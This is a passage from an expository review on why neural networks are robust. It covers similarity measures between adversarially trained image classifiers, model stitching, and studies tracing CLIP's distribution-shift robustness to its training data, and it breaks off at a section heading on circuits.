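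The studies of neurons also concentrate on strong activations and ordinary inputs, while an attacker can exploit weak activations. In the example with 100 overlapping features, each feature adds only 0.005 to the target's reading. Ignoring one such contribution, or 100 in random directions, would hardly matter on an ordinary image. But when all 100 are in the same direction, they add 0.5. The small loss from deleting weak activations on ordinary text therefore doesn't show that they are harmless under attack.

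Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1 would allow a direct comparison on images. If the retrained version is as fragile as the original, tangled neurons cannot be the main reason for the original's fragility. If it is much more robust, the next step would be to find out which architectural changes made the difference and whether they also reduced the overlap between features.

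## Whether robust networks resemble one another

Finding the features in one large network and measuring how they overlap takes a lot of work. That work would be more useful if robust networks were alike, because researchers could study one and apply the result to the rest. Adversarial training does make networks more alike in some respects. But robust networks still differ in others, and two networks can look almost identical on a standard measure of similarity while giving different answers.

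### The argument from resemblance

The hope of explaining many robust networks by studying one depends on an argument like this:

1. Robust networks trained for the same task arrive at similar internal solutions, whatever their architecture or random starting weights.
2. If two robust networks have similar internal solutions, they are robust for the same reason.
3. Researchers can work out why one of these networks is robust.
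4. Therefore, they can explain the robustness of the others too.

Premise 1 is not true of neural networks in general. Wu and colleagues trained 100 small networks that differed only in their starting weights, and their explanation of how such networks combine rearrangements fitted only about half of them. But they did not train these networks to resist attacks. Many functions label ordinary photographs correctly, but far fewer still do so under attack, so robust networks might differ less from one another.

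The universality hypothesis holds that all networks trained for a given task are highly similar. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), Jones, Springer and colleagues argued for a modified universality hypothesis, restricted to robust networks, which they expect to learn similar representations "regardless of exact training conditions". Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, drew the hopeful conclusion that studying a single robust network could give insight into every other one, and perhaps into the nature of robustness itself.

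### Measures of similarity

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, divide measures of similarity between networks into functional measures, which compare outputs, and representational measures, which compare activations inside the networks. Comparing two networks weight by weight doesn't work, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary and different architectures have different weights.

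The simplest functional measure is agreement, the share of images that both networks give the same label, whether or not that label is correct.

The most popular representational measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run the same images through both networks and record one layer's activations in two tables, $R$ and $R'$, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. They subtract each column's average and compute

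$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\|R'^\top R\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F\,\|R'^\top R'\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when neurons in one network rise and fall together with neurons in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1, and reordering the neurons or rotating the whole representation does not change it.

Jones imagines one network with a neuron that detects cats' ears and another with a neuron that detects cats' tails. Suppose we compare layers that contain only those neurons, using images of two cats and two toucans. If all the ears and tails are visible, both neurons output $(1,1,0,0)$, which becomes $(0.5,0.5,-0.5,-0.5)$ after subtracting the average. CKA is then $1^2/(1\times1)=1$, although the networks look at different parts of the cat. If the second cat is sitting on its tail, the tail neuron outputs $(1,0,0,0)$, and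 CKA falls to $0.5^2/(1\times0.75)$, or about 0.33. The networks haven't changed, so the score depends heavily on which images the researchers choose.

Nearest-neighbour overlap measures similarity at a smaller scale. For each image, researchers list the ten other images with the closest representations in each network. They divide the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists have six images in common, the overlap is 6/14, or about 0.43. They then average the overlap over all images.

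Two networks can score perfectly on similarity measures such as CKA and still label images differently. Suppose two networks each turn an image into a single number, and that number is the same in both for every image. Their CKA is then 1. But if the first network puts its decision boundary at 0 and the second at 0.2, they give different labels to an image whose number is 0.1.

### Images that keep only what a network uses

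To separate the ear detector from the tail detector, researchers need images in which ears and tails don't appear together. Jones and colleagues made such images, which they call inverted images, with the procedure that Ilyas and colleagues had used to rebuild CIFAR-10. If the procedure starts from a photograph of a toucan and changes it to match the tail-detecting network's representation of a cat, it produces a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat ears, because that network doesn't detect ears. The ear-detecting network's neuron doesn't respond to this image.

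Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted images. The networks looked similar on photographs largely because the features they used occur together there. But as Jones and colleagues made an architecture more robust, its similarity to every other architecture increased, even on inverted images. This is the main evidence for premise 1, and it is stronger than a high CKA on photographs would be.

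### A wider test of universality

Jones and colleagues used only ImageNet, relied heavily on CKA and did not focus on whether the networks gave the same answers. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) addressed all three limitations in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. They compared convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets, trained either ordinarily or against $L_2$ attacks with budgets from 0.25 to 3. Each comparison was between two architectures trained on the same images with the same budget.

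Besides CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap, they used two other measures to compare the layer just before the class scores. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one network's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Representation topology divergence compares the overall shape of the two sets of representations, such as how they group together.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet100 | CIFAR-10 |
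|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Architectures | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Largest training budget | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Similarity on ordinary images as the budget rises | Increases on all four measures | Significant trend only in neighbour overlap | Significant trend only in neighbour overlap |
| Similarity on inverted images as the budget rises | Increases | Increases | Increases |

The ImageNet results support Jones and colleagues and are evidently not an artifact of using CKA. The other two columns weaken premise 1, because robustness did not consistently make representations more alike on ordinary images. This fits the view of Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), who call the general claim of universality premature in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* and argue that systems become alike to the extent that they develop under similar constraints. The training images are one such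 constraint.

The CIFAR-10 column is weaker evidence than it looks because those networks were not very robust. The ones trained with a budget of 0.5 correctly classified only 27% to 44% of attacked images, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 70.9% at that budget. The ImageNet100 networks were more robust, but their representations were already very similar without adversarial training, which may have left little room for similarity to increase.

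The agreement results were a bigger problem for the hypothesis. On ordinary images, average agreement between networks fell as robustness rose, and comparing the full lists of class probabilities led to the same conclusion. On inverted images, agreement rose with robustness, but the networks still clearly differed.

Lower accuracy probably explains some of the fall in agreement. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 75.8% with ordinary training to 62.8% at a budget of 3. Two networks that made their mistakes independently would both be right on 57% of images if each had the first accuracy, and on 39% if each had the second. Klabunde and colleagues point out that much higher agreement was still possible. Their least and most accurate ImageNet networks at a budget of 3 were right on 53.1% and 69.7% of images, so the two could have agreed on up to 83.4%. Measured against the range of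 possible values, agreement rose with robustness, but Klabunde and colleagues give this little weight because the bottom of the range is unrealistic.

They then tested whether different representations caused the disagreements. If so, two networks' representations should be least similar for the images on which the networks disagreed. In the most robust ImageNet networks, the representations of those images were more similar than those of the rest by three of the four measures. Neighbour overlap, the fourth measure, was lower for those images, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

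The remaining possible source of disagreement was the last layer, which turns the representation into class scores. Klabunde and colleagues replaced this layer in each of the most robust networks and trained only the new layer on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The modified networks agreed with one another more than the original robust networks did, and more than ordinary networks did, except in pairs involving ResNet-18, whose new layer performed poorly. The new layers were less accurate than the old ones, so low accuracy cannot fully explain the earlier disagreement. The networks also lost some robustness.

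How much this weakens premise 1 depends on what counts as an internal solution. The ImageNet networks converge on similar representations up to the layer before the class scores, but their last layers use those representations differently. Premise 2 is also weakened, because a high similarity score is poor evidence that two networks work in the same way if the score barely changes between images on which they agree and images on which they don't.

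### Whether robust networks ignore the same changes

A robust network has to ignore many changes to an image, so one could ask whether two robust networks ignore the same ones. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a test for this:

1. Take a photograph and a picture of random noise.
2. Adjust the noise until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents the photograph. The first network now ignores the difference between the two pictures.
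3. Repeat this for many photographs.
4. Run the photographs and the altered noise pictures through the *second* network, and use CKA to compare its representations of the two sets.

The result is near 1 if the second network also ignores the differences. Nanda and colleagues applied the test to pairs of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. The table gives a range where the result depended on which network came first. For the worst case, the researchers chose pictures that the first network could not tell apart but the second represented as differently as possible.

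| Pair of networks | Ordinary CKA | Shared invariance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.97 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.94 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.08–0.10 |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.41–0.51 | 0.05–0.07 |

The two ordinary networks score as slightly more similar on CKA than the two adversarially trained ones. On the test of shared invariance, the adversarially trained pair scores much higher, which supports premise 1 for networks of the same architecture trained by the same method. In the worst case, however, even two adversarially trained networks share almost no invariance.

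Nanda and colleagues also compared standard adversarial training with TRADES and MART, two variants that use a different loss. The three methods produced ResNet-18s with similar accuracy and robust accuracy, but shared invariance between the networks was mostly only about 0.5. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the methods achieve robustness "in very different ways". If so, premise 1 fails when the training method changes, even if the architecture and dataset stay the same.

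Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) reached a milder conclusion about the same methods in *Beyond Activation Alignment*. They looked for smooth distortions of CIFAR-10 images that one group of ResNet-18s registers more strongly than another, and tested these on new images and new networks. The distortions separated ordinary networks from each robust group by 0.99 to 1.22 on the paper's scale, but separated standard adversarial training from TRADES by only 0.28 and hardly separated standard adversarial training from MART.

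Both findings could be right, because the studies used different kinds of images. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani slightly distorted real images, while Nanda and colleagues started from noise and produced pictures that may look nothing like a photograph. Adversarial training mainly constrains networks near their training images, so an explanation of one robust network might apply to another only for images close to ordinary photographs.

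### Joining halves of different networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of the other and training only a simple linear step between them. In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) stitched mainly ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

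A linear step trained on attacked images could join two robust networks at any layer and keep both accuracy and robust accuracy. This is good evidence for premise 1, because the second network could use the first network's activations, not merely produce similar ones.

A robust network and an ordinary one could also be combined without losing accuracy, but the combination usually lost its robustness. The main exception was a network with early layers from the robust network and final layers from the ordinary one. In a related test, which measured accuracy rather than robustness, the final layers could even come from a network trained on house numbers. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the final layers are easy to exchange because any classifier has by then grouped its images into one cluster per class.

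This matters for premise 2 because Jones and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues compared networks at the layer just before the scores. If an ordinary network's final layers can replace a robust network's, most of the robustness must come from earlier layers. Similarity near the output could then reflect the shared task of sorting images into classes. Balogh and Jelasity find the largest difference between robust and ordinary networks in the middle layers, so comparing networks there would be more informative.

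### Robust models of the visual brain

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with networks used to predict brain activity. They show an image to a network and use a linear formula to predict, from the network's activations, how strongly small regions of a person's brain respond to the same image. Many networks predict these responses about equally well, which might suggest that they all work like the brain.

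*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) used attacks to test whether robust networks resemble one another. The models it attacked predicted brain-scan responses from four people, in areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. Perturbations too faint for people to see greatly changed the predictions of models built on ordinary networks, while models built on adversarially trained networks, the robust models, were much more stable. An attack designed for one ordinary model had little effect on the others, so each was sensitive to different changes even though they predicted the brain equally well. Attacks designed for robust models transferred better, particularly to other robust models, and the directions in which those models were sensitive overlapped more.

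The robust models' sensitivity was also easier to interpret. When McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed larger changes, attacks on a robust model of the face area made pictures look more or less like faces. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a related pattern in image classifiers. Robust classifiers with different architectures stayed sensitive to similar, meaningful regions of an image, while the sensitivity maps of non-robust ones were noisy and had little in common.

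The brain study is limited as evidence of convergence because its robust networks were all ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, while its ordinary networks had many different architectures. The robust networks may therefore resemble one another partly because they share an architecture. McNeal and Ratan Murty make no claim about how robustness arises in the brain. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2026) found only a weak correlation between robustness and average alignment with human vision, although a few specific alignment tests predicted robustness well.

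### Whether resemblance would explain robustness

Resemblance to other robust networks would not explain why a network is robust, even if premise 1 were true without exception and every robust network had the same internal solution. We would still have to explain why the others are robust. The explanation would also fail the test of intervention, because deleting all the other networks would leave this one exactly as robust as before.

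A property that robust networks share might explain their robustness. But a shared property can also be a by-product, just as a margin or flatness measure can correlate with robustness across many networks without causing it. Adversarial training uses attacked images, so networks trained this way may share properties that come from those images and contribute nothing to robustness.

More robust networks may not have representations that move less under attack. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared 48 small digit classifiers, 45 of which were each trained on one of three kinds of one-step attack. When each of these networks was tested on the attack used in its training, the group that lost the least accuracy was also the group whose representations moved furthest, averaged over all three attacks.

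This reversal says more about the attacks than about the networks. One of the three attacks moves every pixel by the full budget. The attack used to train the apparently most robust group moves only the most influential pixel that far and the others less. At the same nominal budget, the stronger attack cost an ordinary network 23.2 percentage points of accuracy and the weaker one only 5.5. Under the stronger attack at the largest budget, the two rankings agreed:

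| Training | Accuracy lost, percentage points | Movement of representations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| On the weaker attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| On the stronger attack | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Still, training on the weaker attack gave about a quarter of the stronger attack's benefit in accuracy and more than half of its benefit in stability, so more stable representations don't bring a proportional gain in correct labels. Stable representations would also be only a shallow explanation of robustness, as a low Lipschitz constant would be.

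Resemblance between robust networks can narrow the search for a better explanation of their robustness. If two networks are equally robust but differ in some property, that property cannot be necessary for their robustness. Stitching experiments can suggest which layers to examine. If researchers found out why one network is robust, they would have reason to expect the same cause in a network that resembles it. At present that expectation is most reasonable for networks with the same architecture, training images and training method. Researchers would still have to change the supposed cause in the second network and measure its robustness again, because a high similarity score might come from parts of the network unrelated to resisting attacks.

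## Training data as the cause of robustness

Isolating the cause of a network's robustness takes an experiment that changes one thing at a time, because comparing robust networks can only show what they have in common. Researchers have run such experiments on CLIP, an image and text model from OpenAI that is unusually robust to distribution shift, and traced most of its advantage to its training images. This explains how the robustness arose, but not what in the trained network makes it robust. Researchers disagree about how much of the advantage comes from training on images similar to the test images.

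### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained both on 400 million captioned images from the web, using a contrastive loss. This loss is low when an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions.

To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a lion". CLIP outputs the label whose caption vector is closest in direction to the photograph's vector, so it can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. "CLIP" is also the name of the training method, which other researchers have applied to other collections of images.

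*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the newer set of test photographs, while OpenAI's CLIP networks lose about 6.

### Effective robustness

Networks with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted data too, so comparing shifted accuracies alone can be misleading. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy expected from its ordinary accuracy. The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to the results of many networks trained on ImageNet. Plotting these networks' shifted accuracy against their ordinary accuracy gives points close to a straight line when each accuracy $a$ is converted to its logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$.

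Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted such a line to the average accuracy on five shifted test sets (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and sketches):

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{expected shifted accuracy})=0.76\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{ImageNet accuracy})-1.49 .$$

OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder correctly classifies 60% of ImageNet test photographs. The logit of 0.60 is about 0.41, so the formula's right-hand side is about −1.18, the logit of 23%. The network's actual accuracy on the shifted images is 44%, so its effective robustness is 21 points. The table applies the formula to several ResNet-50s, using Crabbé and colleagues' rounded accuracies in per cent.

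| Training | ImageNet | Shifted, actual | Shifted, expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's 400 million images | 60 | 44 | 23 | 21 |
| The same network, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76 | 43 | 35 | 8 |
| CLIP, CC-12M (12 million web images) | 36 | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| CLIP, YFCC-15M (15 million Flickr images) | 32 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| CLIP, part of ImageNet with captions | 28 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
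| Ordinary, ImageNet labels | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Fine-tuning, which here means further training on ImageNet's labels, raised ordinary accuracy by 16 points but hardly changed accuracy on shifted images. Effective robustness fell from 21 points to 8 because such a rise in ordinary accuracy normally comes with an improvement on shifted images.

### Eliminating the other causes

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the captions used in training, the captions that define the labels in testing, and the contrastive loss. OpenAI had already found that the network's architecture and size made little difference.

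Earlier experiments by Taori and colleagues, among others, varied the size of the training set. Training on a random subset of the same images lowered ordinary and shifted accuracy together, so the networks stayed on the same line. In the table, too, CC-12M is smaller than YFCC-15M but produced twice the effective robustness.

To test the effect of captions in training, Fang and colleagues needed images with both labels and captions. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. Using the same images, they trained some networks on the captions with CLIP's method and others on the labels in the ordinary way. Both kinds of network fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had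 already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues tested whether captions help when the images are more varied, using YFCC-15M, where CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They first trained an image encoder without captions, by matching altered copies of the same image. Then they fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. The resulting network had effective robustness similar to that of a CLIP network trained on the full collection. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted images, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP network.

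They also tried more than a hundred ways of writing the captions that define the labels in testing, some with random words around the class name. A few raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. The measure can rise even when a network gets worse on both kinds of image. If the ordinary network in the table guessed at random on half of all images, its accuracies would fall from 70% and 30% to about 35% and 15%. The formula predicts a second accuracy of 12% when the first is 35%, so effective robustness would rise from 0 to 3 points.

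The contrastive loss was an unlikely cause, because networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. The remaining candidate was the kinds of images in the training set. The YFCC experiment supports this explanation directly, because networks trained on YFCC were more robust than those trained on ImageNet, whether or not they used CLIP's method.

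Many of these networks were not very accurate, and trends among weak networks may not hold for strong ones. The best network trained on ImageNet-Captions alone, with the original text as captions, reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using only 100 classes, which are easier to learn from limited data. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary labels on 2.4 million images came close to the accuracy and robustness of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. This is further evidence that neither captions nor enormous training sets are necessary for robustness. But Feuer and colleagues also found that architecture, network size, image resolution and the choice of classes could substantially affect accuracy on shifted data.

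*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2025) suggests a larger role for captions. Adding more image styles to the training set made both CLIP networks and ordinary classifiers more robust, but the CLIP networks remained more robust than the classifiers, possibly because captions contain more information than labels. Together, these studies suggest that the training images are the main cause of CLIP's robustness, but not the only one.

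### What robust CLIP encoders have in common

Crabbé and colleagues accepted that training data causes robustness and studied what effect the data had inside the networks. They examined 16 robust CLIP image encoders, covering five architectures and six training sets. They compared these with fine-tuned versions of the same encoders, CLIP networks trained on ImageNet-Captions, and ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They focused on the encoder's final output because the similarity between robust encoders and their fine-tuned versions, measured by CKA, often dropped sharply there.

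In many of the robust encoders, a few activations were far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues call these outlier features and detect them with a statistic called kurtosis:

$$\text{Kurtosis}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i^{(n)}-\mu^{(n)}}{\sigma^{(n)}}\right)^4 .$$

Here $h_i^{(n)}$ is the $i$th of the $d$ activations for image $n$, and $\mu^{(n)}$ and $\sigma^{(n)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that image's activations. The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to extreme values. A representation with fifty activations of 1 and fifty of −1 has a kurtosis of 1, and adding a single activation of 10 raises it to about 25. Activations that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3.

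The networks without effective robustness all had a kurtosis of about 3, while most of the robust encoders were well above that. Outlier features are therefore a sign of robustness, but a network without them is not necessarily fragile. They could be useful because anyone with the network and some ordinary photographs can look for them, without knowing the training data or collecting shifted images.

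Crabbé and colleagues also counted the concepts each network represents. They used 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as "street", "flower" and "swirly", and counted a concept if some direction in the representation reliably separated images with it from images without it. Robust CLIP encoders represented more concepts than ordinary classifiers did. But two of the three kinds of network trained on ImageNet-Captions also represented more, despite having no effective robustness, so the number of concepts does not distinguish robust networks from others. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that this number depends on the text used in training.

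The robust encoders also represent an average of 3 to 16 concepts per direction, as in superposition. This average does not track robustness either, since it is 3.0 for OpenAI's ResNet-50 and 10.5 for two of the ImageNet-Captions networks.

### Whether outlier features cause robustness

Fine-tuning provides a partial test. Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller and a larger network from CoCa, another family of image and text models, on ImageNet. The table shows the results.

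| | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Effective robustness before | Effective robustness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CoCa | 12.0 | 3.6 | 24 | 14 |
| Larger CoCa | 15.5 | 4.6 | 34 | 21 |

Most of the robustness evidently does not depend on outlier features. Kurtosis and effective robustness both fell, as one would expect if outlier features caused robustness, but kurtosis's excess over 3 fell by about 90% and effective robustness by only about 40%.

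Crabbé and colleagues also averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned CLIP networks in varying proportions. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the mixture is

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1 in the OpenAI and LAION networks, effective robustness and kurtosis declined together. In networks trained on smaller collections, effective robustness peaked at $\alpha=0.4$, and kurtosis fell substantially only after that point. This close match does not establish that kurtosis causes robustness, because the number of concepts followed the same pattern, and the ImageNet-Captions networks had already shown that having many concepts does not make a network robust. Anything that fine-tuning gradually removes might track effective robustness just as closely.

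There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that large individual activations are the cause. CLIP's choice of label depends only on the angles between the image vector and the caption vectors. Applying the same random rotation to all these vectors would leave the angles and labels unchanged, but it would spread one large activation over all the coordinates and bring the kurtosis close to 3. Kurtosis can therefore change without affecting robustness, so it fails the test of intervention, as the output margin did.

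A particular direction in the representation could still matter, because rotating the coordinates does not remove it. Crabbé and colleagues measured each direction's importance by its weight in the class scores and by how closely image vectors typically align with it. Every robust CLIP encoder had one direction that was far more important than the average. In two of OpenAI's vision transformers, this direction was best at detecting textures such as "meshed" and "perforated". After fine-tuning, it was best at detecting a martial arts gym in one and a tennis court in the other. The ImageNet-Captions networks also had unusually important directions but were not robust.

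Crabbé and colleagues removed the least important 80% of directions with little effect on accuracy or effective robustness, but ordinary classifiers also kept their accuracy after the same treatment. They did not remove only the outlier features, which would have been a more direct test. They hypothesize that large, varied training sets produce both outlier features and robustness. That would make outlier features a sign of robustness rather than a cause of it, which fits the fine-tuning results better.

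### A different source dataset

Effective robustness depends on which test set is used to measure ordinary accuracy. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP networks trained on YFCC. The YFCC networks did better than expected on ImageNetV2 when ordinary accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet networks did better than expected when it was measured on YFCC. Each group appeared robust relative to its lower accuracy on the other group's data.

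They therefore predicted shifted accuracy from two ordinary accuracies, $a_1$ and $a_2$, one for each training set:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{expected shifted accuracy})=w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(a_1)+w_2\,\mathrm{logit}(a_2)+b .$$

They repeated the comparison with CLIP networks trained on 15 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The average effective robustness of these networks was 5.96 points with only ImageNet as the source and zero with both sources. The two-source formula also fitted the results much better. On ImageNet-R, the set of art and cartoons, it explained 98% of the variation, compared with 22% for the one-source formula.

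Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge this result but continue to use ImageNet as their only source. That is reasonable for their purpose, because CLIP networks do handle art and sketches differently from ImageNet classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues challenge the idea that CLIP generalizes unusually well from its *own* training data. If anything, they strengthen the claim that data is the cause of robustness, since accuracy on the two training distributions predicts almost everything about how these networks perform on shifted images.

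### Similarity between training and test images

Researchers built the shifted test sets to differ from ImageNet, not from images on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the test sketches had near duplicates in LAION, but only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training images. CLIP's accuracy was about 69% on sketches with a duplicate in LAION and 35% on those with no close counterpart.

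To find out how much close matches mattered, they removed every LAION image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image did, which was 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP network trained on the rest classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly, compared with 50.2% for one trained on all the images. The trend for ImageNet classifiers predicts about 14%. Close matches therefore accounted for only about 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP exceeded the prediction.

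Several of the same researchers later argued that this test had been too lenient (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes similar sketches of dogs from the training set but leaves sketches of many other things. They estimated that a version of the earlier training set filtered against six test sets still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images, which they called renditions.

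The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that recognise photographs and renditions. With these classifiers, they extracted 57 million photographs. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Test photographs | Test renditions |
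|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions, such as art and sketches, when its training data contained none, and the relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to renditions therefore came from training on them. This does not explain all of its advantage, because on shifted photographs (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A), the network trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as those trained on all of LAION.

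The same work suggests a problem with the two-source comparison. At least 7.9% of LAION's images are renditions, so a test set drawn from LAION probably contains some too. The comparison uses accuracy on that test set to predict accuracy on sketches, but the two may partly measure the same ability, which could be why CLIP's advantage disappeared.

Kempf and colleagues then showed that training on varied styles can help a network even when the test style isn't among them. They trained small CLIP networks on photographs of every class plus different mixtures of other styles, and tested them on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

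| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches, per cent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same styles, and sketches of other possible answers | 28.1 |
| The same styles, and sketches of things that are not possible answers | 36.9 |
| The same styles, and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3 |

Training on other styles alone raised accuracy by more than ten points, which is hard to explain by similarity to the test sketches. Adding sketches of other classes the network could choose then lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspect the network learned the shortcut that a sketch always belongs to a class it has seen in sketches. Sketches of unrelated things avoided this problem and helped. Sketches of the test classes themselves still added another seven points.

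Researchers have since looked for tests that large training sets are less likely to have covered. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that leaked test data often compromises evaluations of CLIP. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six kinds of distortion for *LAION-C*, intended to be unfamiliar even to networks trained on LAION. These were difficult for current models, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Exposure to the test distortions is therefore unlikely to explain all the robustness of modern networks.

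Work from 2026 still points to the importance of training data coverage. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) connected image models to language models when both already recognised a concept, such as a zebra. If the images and text used to connect them contained no zebras, the combined model failed to detect zebras.

Other recent results suggest that data is not the only cause. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested classifiers that learn what examples of each class look like, instead of only what separates the classes. On collections of face photographs and online comments, they had better effective robustness than ordinary classifiers. *CLIMP* (2026) replaced CLIP's usual transformers with another architecture and gained two points in average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet. *Benefit of Structured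 Representations* (2026) built rotational symmetry into a network, which raised accuracy by 15 points when the network was trained on one collection of pet photographs and tested on another. The last two gains are in accuracy, not effective robustness, so higher ordinary accuracy may account for part of them.

### What the data explanation leaves open

Training data is a better answer to the question of where a network's robustness came from than to the other two why-questions. It can also explain why one network is more robust than another if only their training data differed, as with the CLIP networks trained with and without renditions. But it does not identify the structure in the weights that makes a network robust. It also cannot explain differences in robustness between networks with the same training data, such as the two digit classifiers that differed only in their random seeds.

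Kempf and colleagues looked for that structure by studying a failure. One of their training mixtures included Quickdraw, a set of very simple doodles. CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes whose doodles appeared in training, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes, although it had seen those classes in photographs and several other styles. Half of the captions mentioned the style, which might have led the network to represent doodles separately from other images. Removing the style from the captions brought the final representations of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on doodles from the other classes fell to 0.7%.

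Kempf and colleagues then looked at earlier layers. For each class and style, they identified a circuit, which consists of the neurons that contributed most to the network's answer and the strongest connections between them. On a scale where identical circuits score 1, the circuits for doodles had an average similarity of 0.218 to those for the same classes in other styles, while the other styles averaged 0.268. The intermediate representations of doodles also differed more from the rest. They conclude that a network can recognize a class in a new style only if it processes that style with largely the same components as the others. They did not alter any circuits to test this, so shared circuits could also be a by-product of whatever makes the network generalize.

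## Tracing one network's behaviour through its circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces one of its behaviours. For a few simple tasks, researchers can recover the circuits of a robust language model and an ordinary one and compare them. This shows how each model does the task, but not why the robust one withstands attack. Experiments that remove parts of a network, or transplant them into another, come closer to explaining robustness, although the clearest results concern whole layers rather than circuits.

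### Recovering a circuit

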